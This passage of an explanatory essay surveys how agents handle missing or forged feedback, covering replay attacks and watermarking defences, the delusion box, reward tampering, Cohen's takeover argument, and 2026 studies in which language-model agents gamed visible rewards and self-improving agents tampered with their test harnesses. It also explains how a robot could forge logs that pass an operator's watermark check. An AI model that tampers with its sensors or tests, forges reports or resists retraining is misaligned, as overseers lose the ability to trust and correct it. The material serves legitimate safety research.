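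In the example, the agent has a guaranteed probability of 0.7 for every level up to 0.8 and none above that, so the integral is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The integral always gives the worst case, so this is the bottom of the range. When rewards run from −1 to 0, the integral starts at −1 and adds 0.56, giving −0.44. Assigning the worst reward to the missing future gives the same result, since 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.44.

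The table adds a third option, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.7 so that they sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter call this the most common proposal for removing the loss.

| Possible rewards | Safe action | Risky action, loss as death | Risky action, loss as ignorance | Risky action, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
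| −1 to 0 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

The death reading and the ignorance reading agree in the first row because the lowest possible reward there is 0, which is also the value the death reading gives to the missing future. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two always agree when rewards are non-negative and include 0. In the last row they lead to opposite choices. Under the ignorance reading, the agent chooses the safe action in every row, because the worst case shifts with the scale. Rescaling also makes the choice independent of the scale, but the agent then chooses the risky action every time, because rescaling ignores the gap.

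Assuming the worst about unseen rewards doesn't always make an agent avoid its own end. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which one action always earns 1. The other earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on, so always taking the first action is worth 1. If the agent treats the end of the interaction as death, with no further reward, always taking the second action is worth 2/3, and it chooses the first. If it treats the missing rewards as unseen and assumes each is 1, the worst available, always taking the second action is worth 4/3, and it chooses the second.

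Wyeth and Hutter also show that a computer can approximate the Choquet value from below, with estimates that only rise towards it. When rewards can be negative, this is not generally possible for the value under the death reading. This technical advantage doesn't show that the missing probability represents ignorance. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The safe action's value of 0.6 lies inside the range from 0.56 to 0.86, so an agent that gave more weight to the better possibilities could reasonably take the risk.

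If the interaction really can end, a designer can avoid the default of 0 by specifying what the ending is worth. Martin and colleagues' model allows an explicit death state with any chosen reward, and Wyeth and Hutter's allows a separate value for every history that stops. For the valve robot, the ending's value should depend on what the robot has done. If it opens the valve and then loses power, the water keeps flowing, and whoever wanted the valve open still benefits.

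## How can an agent tell that its feedback has been forged?

Unlike a missing reading, a forged one gives the agent no obvious sign that anything is wrong. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before each attack. The program then played the recording to the control room in a loop while it ran the centrifuges fast enough to tear themselves apart.

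### Why a replay looks normal

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings while everything is working and later sends them in place of the live ones. The attacker doesn't need to understand the plant. An obvious defence is to compare each reading with the forward model's prediction and raise an alarm if the errors are unusually large. Suppose x is how far the flow in the valve robot's pipe is from normal, and u is the robot's adjustment to the valve:

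x′ = 0.5x + u + noise

The noise has a variance of 1, and the sensor reports x exactly. If the robot makes no adjustments, its prediction errors also have a variance of 1. The variance stays at 1 during a replay, because the old readings followed the same equation when the attacker recorded them. The one exception is the first replayed reading, which is unrelated to the live reading before it. Its typical error is about 1.3 instead of 1, too small a difference to notice.

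Checking the readings against the efference copy doesn't help if the robot's commands depend only on the readings. Suppose the robot always sets u to −0.2x. When it receives old readings, it repeats the commands it gave during the recording, and the next old readings match what those commands should produce. An unusual command, such as an order to shut the valve, would expose a simple replay, because the recorded flow would not fall. But a forger who knows the robot's control rule doesn't need a recording. Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that a compromised sensor could simulate the plant, add noise, and report the result without measuring anything.

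*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the standard anomaly detector, which is based on squared prediction errors, is useless against replay attacks in many linear systems.

### A signal only the sender knows

In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random amount to each command and checks whether the readings respond to it. Others may know how the controller generates these amounts, but not the amounts themselves. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) compares the watermark to a nonce, a number used once to prove that a reply is fresh.

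The watermark test depends on the efference copy, the agent's record of the command it sent, because only the sender knows what feedback that command should produce. The nervous system subtracts this expected feedback, called reafference, from its sensory input. The watermark test instead checks that the expected feedback is present, and treats its absence as a warning that the feedback may be forged.

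Suppose the robot's only adjustments are random amounts, e, with a variance of 1. It multiplies each one by the next reading and averages the products over 100 steps. A live reading contains the latest e, so the average should be near 1, the variance of e. A replayed reading is unrelated to the latest e, even if the robot was using a watermark when the attacker recorded the reading, so the average should be near 0. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.19 when the readings are live and 0.16 during a replay. If the robot raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.5, the chances of a false alarm and of a missed replay are both below 1 per cent.

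Satchidanandan and Kumar use two tests so that they can also catch forgeries other than simple replays of old readings. In the first, the robot subtracts half the previous reading from each new one, which should leave e plus the noise, with a variance of 2. In the second, it also subtracts e, which should leave a variance of 1. A replay passes the first test but fails the second, with a variance of 3. A sensor stuck at 0 fails the first test, because the subtraction leaves nothing, but passes the second, because −e has a variance of 1.

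They prove that a sensor can pass both tests indefinitely only if the average power of the distortion it adds is zero. The sensor can calculate the sum of e and the noise from the true flow, but it can't separate them, so it can't change the noise without also disturbing the match with e. If the system is stable and the sensor keeps passing both tests, the mean squared difference between the reported and true values tends to zero. This holds even if every sensor is dishonest, provided that the actuator is honest and its model of the plant is correct.

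### What the watermark costs

The random adjustments also disturb the flow that the robot is trying to keep steady. If the watermark has variance s, the variance of the flow in this example is (1 + s)/0.75, so the watermark above, with s = 1, doubles it from 1.33 to 2.67. In 100 steps, that watermark separates live from replayed readings by about six standard deviations of the replayed average. The table shows how many steps other watermarks would need to separate them equally well.

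| Variance of the watermark | Variance of the flow | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | No test possible |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 550 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 250 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 63 |

A weak watermark degrades performance only slightly but takes longer to reveal a forgery. Making the watermark very strong speeds up detection only a little more, because the watermark itself makes the readings more variable.

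Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, let the operator limit the loss of control performance and then find the watermark that is easiest to detect within that limit. If the plant has several actuators, the best design usually puts all the randomness into a single combination of commands. Using the watermark only some of the time also reduces the loss of performance. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit its average use during normal operation and derive a policy based on two thresholds for the probability of an attack. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, replace the added noise with the controller's own state estimate, fed back into its commands after a random delay. They report that this can match or improve on ordinary noise in a temperature-control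 example.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a watermark on a real, scaled-down water network with motorised valves and flow meters on the supply to six consumer tanks. In an earlier experiment, an attacker who replayed all the relevant readings could steal water without triggering the alarm. Their watermark varied each valve at random between 25 and 45 per cent open. The changes had to be large to show up in the flow, which was already close to its maximum above 45 per cent. With 250 readings per test, they detected every replay at five of the tanks but only 71 per cent at the sixth. With 10 readings, they detected between 53 and 88 per cent, depending on the tank.

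The method maintained the water supply on average, but it used more energy and wore the valves faster. It wouldn't suit a valve that can only be fully open or shut. The researchers also didn't test recordings made while the watermark was running. Their detector compares the overall distribution of prediction errors, whereas the test in the worked example rejects these recordings too because it matches each reading to a particular adjustment.

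### When the test fails

The watermark doesn't protect against someone who knows it. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, prove that the standard detector can't catch an adversary who can estimate the watermark exactly. Keeping the list of random numbers secret may not be enough, since an adversary who can read the robot's commands may be able to infer the numbers. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a more robust watermark for the case where the adversary knows the plant and sees some of the live commands.

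A wrong forward model can cause false alarms. If the valve has stiffened so that each adjustment changes the flow by half the expected amount, the average product for live readings falls from 1 to 0.5. That is the alarm threshold, so the robot would suspect forgery about half the time. If the valve has jammed, the average is 0, as in a replay, even though every reading is true. A failed test therefore shows that the link between command and reading is broken, but not whether an attacker or a fault broke it.

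The robot could keep its model up to date by learning from its responses to the watermark. Liu, Mo and colleagues prove that their method's estimates converge to the plant's true parameters. But in the 2018 version, Liu and colleagues assumed that nobody attacks the system while it is learning. If a replay ran from the beginning, the robot would learn that its adjustments have no effect, and the forged readings would fit its model perfectly.

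Short attacks are also hard to detect. Over 10 steps, the average product during a replay has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it often exceeds the threshold by chance. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) extend the method to systems whose dynamics change, such as a moving car, but they guarantee detection only for persistent attacks and only in the limit of infinite time. They also note that the method can't detect attacks that leave no trace in the readings. In the sealed room, for example, the flow could respond normally to every adjustment while water leaked out beyond the sensor.

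### Outvoting corrupted sensors

A robot that has detected a forgery still doesn't know the true flow, but if it has several sensors, it may be able to work it out from the uncorrupted ones. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) determined how many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate when it doesn't know which ones they are.

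Suppose two possible states of the pipe, A and B, would produce different readings on only four of the robot's sensors. The true state is A, but an attacker controls two of the four and makes them report what they would in state B. Two sensors now indicate A, two indicate B, and the rest fit both. The robot would receive the same readings if B were true and the attacker controlled the other two, so it cannot calculate from them which state is real.

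In general, the robot can recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors only if, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would respond differently at some point during the observations. Fewer than half its sensors can therefore be corrupted, so with five sensors it can tolerate at most two corrupted ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, but real equipment may well be an exception. If one of the five sensors is a thermometer that never responds to the flow, only four help estimate it, and the robot can tolerate only one corrupted sensor.

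The result assumes that the robot has an exact model of the plant's linear dynamics, that there is no ordinary noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can be of any size. The best estimator finds the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors, but this search is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead, which is efficient but guarantees the right answer only under a stricter condition. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives conditions for recovery when the attacker can corrupt commands as well as readings.

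A watermark can expose a forgery even when every sensor is corrupt, but using it to recover the true state requires a majority of the sensors to be uncorrupted. Having more sensors also doesn't protect the agent if they all send their readings through the same network and an attacker takes it over.

### Forging the prediction instead

An attacker can also target the prediction rather than the reading. An agent that works in a computer terminal could use a world model to predict what a command would do, and run it only if the result looks safe. In *False Prophets* (2026), Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues tested how easy it is to make such predictions fail. To imitate an attacker with few resources, they used a free language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of weakness. They then compared the predictions of two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World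 Model, with what happened when the scripts ran.

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output of 48 per cent of the scripts, and Code World Model 23 per cent. They did better at predicting the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded, but mostly when the program succeeded.

| How the script ended | Scripts | Exit code correct, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code correct, Code World Model |
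|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| With an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

This bias towards success is dangerous in a safety check, which has to recognise the rare command that will go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a script is meant to delete temporary files from a workspace. The world model's prediction relies on the computer having a setting for the workspace's location. The setting doesn't exist, so the real command deletes system programs instead.

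The highest failure rate was 95 per cent, for Qwen-AgentWorld on scripts that depended on the outside environment, such as the state of a network connection. Nobody could predict some of these outputs from the script alone, and a wrong prediction isn't necessarily harmful. The figure shows that attackers can easily find commands that the model mispredicts, but not that they can make it predict whatever they like. When scripts contained hidden instructions, Qwen-AgentWorld mostly ignored them and predicted 96 per cent of the outputs correctly. Imgrund and colleagues did not publish a complete attack on a working agent, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model.

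They recommend treating the world model as untrusted and limiting what commands can do on the real system. They also suggest repeating a prediction several times, which can reveal that a result is random. Repetition would be less useful against a false assumption that the model makes every time, like the one about the missing setting.

### Whose secret it is

A software agent can check its tools with a simple watermark. For example, it could write a random string to a file and then use the tool to read the file back. A canned or invented result would not contain the string. This check would reassure the agent but not its user, because an agent that never used the tool could still report the string it had chosen.

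The valve robot's watermark has the same limitation. It protects the robot against a forger who doesn't know e. But if the overseer is worried that the robot itself may falsify the readings, the robot's report that it found its watermark in them is no evidence that they are real, because the robot knows what a convincing response would look like. Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee also assumes that the party adding the signal is honest.

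The operator therefore needs a secret signal that reaches the pipe without passing through the robot. The operator could vary the pump pressure slightly at random and check whether the flow that the robot reports varies with it. This would expose a replay or an invented log, but it might not expose a robot that sees the true flow as it happens and also lies about its commands. Such a robot could subtract the effect of its actual valve movements from the true flow and add the remaining variation, which the pump caused, to a false record. To rule this out, the operator would also need a record of the valve's movements that the robot can't alter.

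## When does an agent gain by interfering with its own sensors?

The valve robot can raise its flow reading with a magnet, but it has a reason to do so only if it values high readings rather than open valves. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines an extreme version of this choice, in which an agent can set its sensor readings to anything it likes.

### The delusion box

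Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d, for the box to run. If the world sends the observation oₑ, the agent receives

o = d(oₑ)

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, and the agent has to discover by exploring that it exists. Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI that differ only in what they value.

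The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

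P > 1/(2 − r̄)

if not before. For an agent that averages 0.5, this threshold is 67 per cent, and for one that averages 0.9 it is 91 per cent. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so good honest earnings only delay the switch.

The goal-seeking agent wants to observe a particular result, and each step of delay halves the result's value. If getting the result without the box takes five steps and the box can produce the same observations in one, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict. An agent that cared only about reducing its prediction error could likewise succeed by making its own sensors useless.

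The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. If it always used a box that it programmed itself, it would stop learning, because the box's output contains no information about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their arguments for all four agents are informal rather than full proofs.

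The reinforcement-learning agent has to change only the reward part of its observation, so it can delude itself and still observe the world accurately, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to give up accurate observations. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code intact, because the box guarantees it the maximum reward as long as it survives unmodified.

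A knowledge-seeking agent would be a poor choice for operating valves, since it might learn more by leaving them shut. A designer needs an agent that pursues a particular outcome but gains nothing by interfering with its own sensors.

### Valuing the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses the example of Hibbard's dogs, which are out of sight. Hibbard believes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. This judgement is about the dogs in Hibbard's mental model of the house, not about anything Hibbard can see. An artificial agent could similarly infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model.

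This removes the valve robot's incentive to use the magnet. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the valve is open. With the magnet in place, the sensor will read 10 whether the valve is open or shut, so by Bayes' rule the reading leaves the belief at 0.6. This requires the robot's model to include the magnet's effect on the sensor. Otherwise, the robot will take the reading of 10 as proof that the valve is open, and may keep using magnets because it believes they open valves.

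Hibbard tests the idea on a small mathematical example. The environment has three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will never do this, because it needs the two visible variables to keep track of the hidden one. After 50 steps without real observations, the chance that no disruption had occurred would be only 61 per cent.

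The agent in this example has two reasons to leave its observations alone. Changing them would not improve its score, and it would lose useful information. The second reason depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Using the box still wouldn't improve that agent's score, but because the agent would lose no useful information, even a slight advantage could be enough to lead it to use the box.

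Before the agent has learned its model, a designer also has to specify what it should value. In Hibbard's example the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches exactly one variable in the model. A real agent might be told to value John Smith's health, and it would have to find both John Smith and his health in a model nobody has seen yet. It might find no match, or several. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when reward depends on a hidden state, the problem is in general unlearnable, even without irreversible mistakes, so designers can't in general leave the agent to discover for itself which hidden states are good.

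In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model but argues that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot. This is true of gross errors, but a model can be accurate enough for everyday work and still be wrong about a sensor. If the robot has never seen the reading and the flow disagree, it has no evidence against a model that treats them as the same thing.

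### Two routes to the same reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams of cause and effect to find out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They distinguish changing the program that computes the reward from changing the information that program receives. The second is the magnet problem. If the robot's reward depends on the sensor reading, the diagram contains two routes:

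turn the valve → water flows → reading → reward

hold up the magnet → sensor misreads → reading → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A designer who removes the path through the sensor therefore removes the incentive to interfere with it, however capable the agent is. But a path doesn't prove there is an incentive. For example, if the agent could interfere only by holding a magnet near the sensor, the magnet might be too weak to affect the reading.

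In the running example, a simulated robot earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares at a time, and it can add false diamonds to its view, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with false diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

If the robot also steers by the camera that its reward program uses, it has some reason to keep the lens clear. Giving the reward program a separate camera would remove this reason and make tampering more attractive.

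One remedy is history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just its latest observation. Such a reward function can give nothing for a reading of 10 if the robot picked up a magnet first. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed way of choosing actions reliably does the task, because the function can be written to reward the agent only while it acts that way. In the diamond example, it would reward the robot for taking one step up, one step right and then stopping. But an engineer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A useful reward function has to reward success by routes that nobody has listed, and the proof doesn't show how to find such a function.

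The other remedy builds on Hibbard's idea and computes reward from the agent's belief state. Observations then matter only because they inform the belief. This works under several assumptions:

- The reward function correctly interprets the agent's beliefs. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the valve is open as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the second for the opposite outcome.
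- The agent does not try to influence its own future model. Everitt and colleagues ensure this by having the agent plan as if its present model will choose all its later actions. An agent that takes future changes into account may instead resist retraining.
- The model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, for example, the agent might gain by changing what they found.
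- Observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Otherwise the belief state can't represent that progress either.

Belief-based reward also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues address this separately by having the agent judge future states with its current reward function, so it has no incentive to install one that gives higher rewards.

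### Is the reward for the outcome or the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which has to learn its goal from rewards cannot tell from observation alone what the rewards are for. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the valve opens. It might conclude that the reward is for opening the valve, or that it is for causing a 1 to arrive. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the equipment works and nobody touches it. If the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first explanation, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after a thousand turns under those conditions.

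The robot could test the outcome explanation against the signal explanation by holding the magnet to the sensor with the valve shut. If a 1 arrives, the outcome explanation's prediction was false. If a 0 arrives, perhaps because an operator noticed, the signal explanation still fits, because the signal was also 0. No test of this kind can rule out the signal explanation, since the robot can record only the rewards that arrive.

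Whether the test is worth trying depends largely on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose honest work yields an average reward of 0.9 a turn, and using the magnet yields 1 a turn if the signal explanation is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot gives that explanation a probability of 0.1. Trying the magnet once risks an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the explanation is right, the robot can gain an extra 0.1 on every remaining turn. With 1,000 turns left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10, so the robot should try the magnet. With 10 turns left, the expected gain is only 0.1, so it should keep working. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or designing the agent to plan only a short way ahead, as one possible safeguard.

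In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen lists the six assumptions behind the argument, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal explanation.
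4. It can find an experiment that separates the explanations, and the experiment is cheap whichever one is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from one test with a magnet to a struggle for control. An agent convinced that the signal is what matters would want to protect it from anyone who might interrupt it, and Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would cause everyone to die. The argument about the magnet depends only on the first four assumptions, so a reader can accept it and still doubt that conclusion.

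The assumption about bias seems the most open to challenge. Cohen accepts that an agent which has only played chess may well favour the simple explanation that reward comes from winning, because an explanation involving a computer and a memory cell would take much longer to specify. Cohen expects this advantage to disappear for agents that work in the real world, because they will already have a detailed model of computers and sensors.

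Cohen also rejects Everitt and colleagues' remedy, arguing that it works only if somebody gives the agent a perfect model of its environment. That objection seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model. But somebody still has to write or train the reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs, and training it on examples in which the valve and the sensor always agree brings back the same ambiguity.

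### Do trained agents want reward?

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that predicts its reward and chooses the actions that maximise it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training doesn't usually produce such an agent. In the methods Turner considers, reward makes the preceding behaviour more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but if it has come to want a tidy room, it has no reason to press the button. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

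Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, and limits the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. Turner also concedes that pressing the reward button by chance early in training would make an agent more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

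Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well unless it deliberately pursues reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces points in each one. Once it had learned this strategy, it would probably consider using it elsewhere. Turner agrees that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward, but points out that it would reinforce ordinary thoughts about the task just as strongly.

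A third view is that reward is evidence. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx compared reward signals to the signals from the retina that help us judge distance. Both update a representation of something else, so on this view an artificial reward is like an optical illusion and not a real gain. A well-designed agent might treat its reward this way, but the comparison doesn't establish that training will produce such an agent.

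These arguments don't show how often trained agents will pursue reward for its own sake, but an agent can learn to tamper without that motive. If covering a sensor has earned more reward than leaving it alone, training will make the agent more likely to cover it.

### When it pays to cover the sensor

An agent can tamper with its sensor by blocking a reading as well as by forging one. Suppose the robot has just turned a stiff valve, which opens 60 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before the reading arrives, the robot can cover the sensor, which reduces its reward by 0.05 and means the training program receives ⊥. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it leaves the sensor alone, but if it covers the sensor, its reward depends on how the program handles ⊥.

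Of three ways to fill in a missing reading, only using the average so far makes it worthwhile for the robot to cover its sensor. If the program fills in zero, covering earns 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. If it fills in the average, which is 0.9 because most valves are easier than this one, covering earns 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If it fills in the expected value of the valve's state, which is 0.6 for a valve that is probably open, covering earns 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, less than the 0.6 the robot expects if it leaves the sensor uncovered.

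Scoring missing feedback as 0 looks safe here only because failure also scores 0. If the designer scores success as 0 and failure as −1, the agent averages 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 with the sensor uncovered, so it gains by covering the sensor and scoring 0.

| What the robot does, and what the program enters for ⊥ | Success 1, failure 0 | Success 0, failure −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sensor uncovered | 0.60 | −0.40 |
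| Covers it, program enters zero | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Covers it, program enters the usual reading | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Covers it, program enters the expected value of the state | 0.55 | −0.45 |

On the second scale, imputing zero treats every missing reading as a success, so the robot gains 0.35 by covering the sensor. It gains whenever the imputed value exceeds the expected reward by more than the penalty for covering. Valuing the expected state makes the imputed value equal to the expected reward on any scale, so the robot always loses exactly 0.05 by covering the sensor.

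When the usual reading is imputed, covering sensors can also raise the reward for covering them. Suppose half the valves are easy and open 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are stiff and open 60 per cent of the time. The average reading is at first 0.775, so covering the sensor on a stiff valve earns 0.725 instead of 0.6. Once the robot covers the sensor on every stiff valve, only the easy valves contribute readings. The average then rises to 0.95 and covering earns 0.90, so the robot's performance would appear in the log to have improved.

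Valuing the expected state works only if the program has all the information the robot has. Suppose the robot detects through its wrist that the valve has jammed, and its belief that the valve is open falls to 0.1. If the program still uses a probability of 0.6, covering the sensor earns 0.55 and leaving it alone earns 0.1. The program could correct for this by treating the covered sensor as evidence. If the robot covers its sensor only after detecting a jam, ⊥ indicates failure, as it did with the shared power supply.

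### Why free information should not hurt

An agent that values the state of the world should normally want its sensors uncovered. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson gave a similar argument in 1931.

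The proof compares choosing one action now with choosing the best action for each possible observation. Suppose a second turn is certain to leave the stiff valve open but lowers the total value by 0.2. Without a reading, the robot should turn again, because that is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and stopping is worth only 0.6. With a reading, it can stop if the valve is open and turn again if it is shut, which is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the reading adds 0.12. An agent can always ignore what it sees and act as it would have anyway, so on average looking can't make its decision worse.

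Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem's conclusion is false in general and examines the proof's assumptions. In Schwarz's version, the value of a result depends only on the agent's act and the state of the world. Imputation breaks this condition because the reward also depends on whether a reading arrived. When the program enters 0.9 for ⊥, the robot loses 0.9 by leaving the sensor uncovered if the turn failed, and gains only 0.1 if the turn worked. Letting the reading through lowers the robot's reward by 0.3 on average, so the evidence is no longer free.

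The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't affect the outcome. A robot that wants the valve open could gain by covering a sensor if its operator would shut the valve after seeing a high reading. So even an agent that values the right state, and therefore has no reason to deceive itself, can have a reason to deceive other people.

### Tests on language-model agents

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models take such opportunities. They made text versions of nine small grid worlds that researchers designed in 2017 to study safety. In some of these worlds, the agent sees a reward while the experimenters keep a hidden score for what they want. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in every world. The prompt gave them the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the task.

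In the closest test of sensor tampering, the agent's task is to water tomato plants, but it can also make every plant look watered without watering any. The visible reward is based on how many plants look watered, and the hidden score on how many actually are.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
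| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models earned more visible reward than their watering justified, and the one with no gap watered the most. But all four scored far below the visible maximum, so none came close to tampering with full effect. Nobody had told the models what the task was, so the gap may partly reflect confusion. In a separate boat race environment, telling one model its goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. A model can also score well by accident. In another test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

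Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. These did not include the tomato world, but one tested something similar, a shortcut that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the penalty whether or not one is present. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no such gap between them. Training raised the visible reward much more than the hidden score. In two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the visible reward reached about 25 and the hidden score about 10, while the third run stalled. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, though its training stopped before the scores had settled.

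The researchers tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and more precise credit for each step, but none of these removed the problem. They conclude that the models found a rewarding strategy so quickly that they never discovered the safe one. If so, a trained agent can exploit missing feedback without having reward as its goal, which is consistent with Turner's argument.

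### Agents that rewrite their own tests

An agent that can edit its own software has many more opportunities to tamper. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly modify their harness, the software that runs a language model's tools, tests each new version and records the results. Its definition of harness tampering includes false scores, missing records, results credited to the wrong version and access to files that should be off limits.

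To find a reliable auditor, they inserted pairs of edits into real changes from three such systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 was best at judging whether a given edit was tampering, with 90.4 per cent accuracy. For the audit, they chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, which caught 74.9 per cent of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones when it had to find them unaided.

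They then ran it on the published records of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, a research system that changes its workspace but not its own harness. In the table, an iteration is one round of changes.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
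| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

(The last column is an average over runs.)

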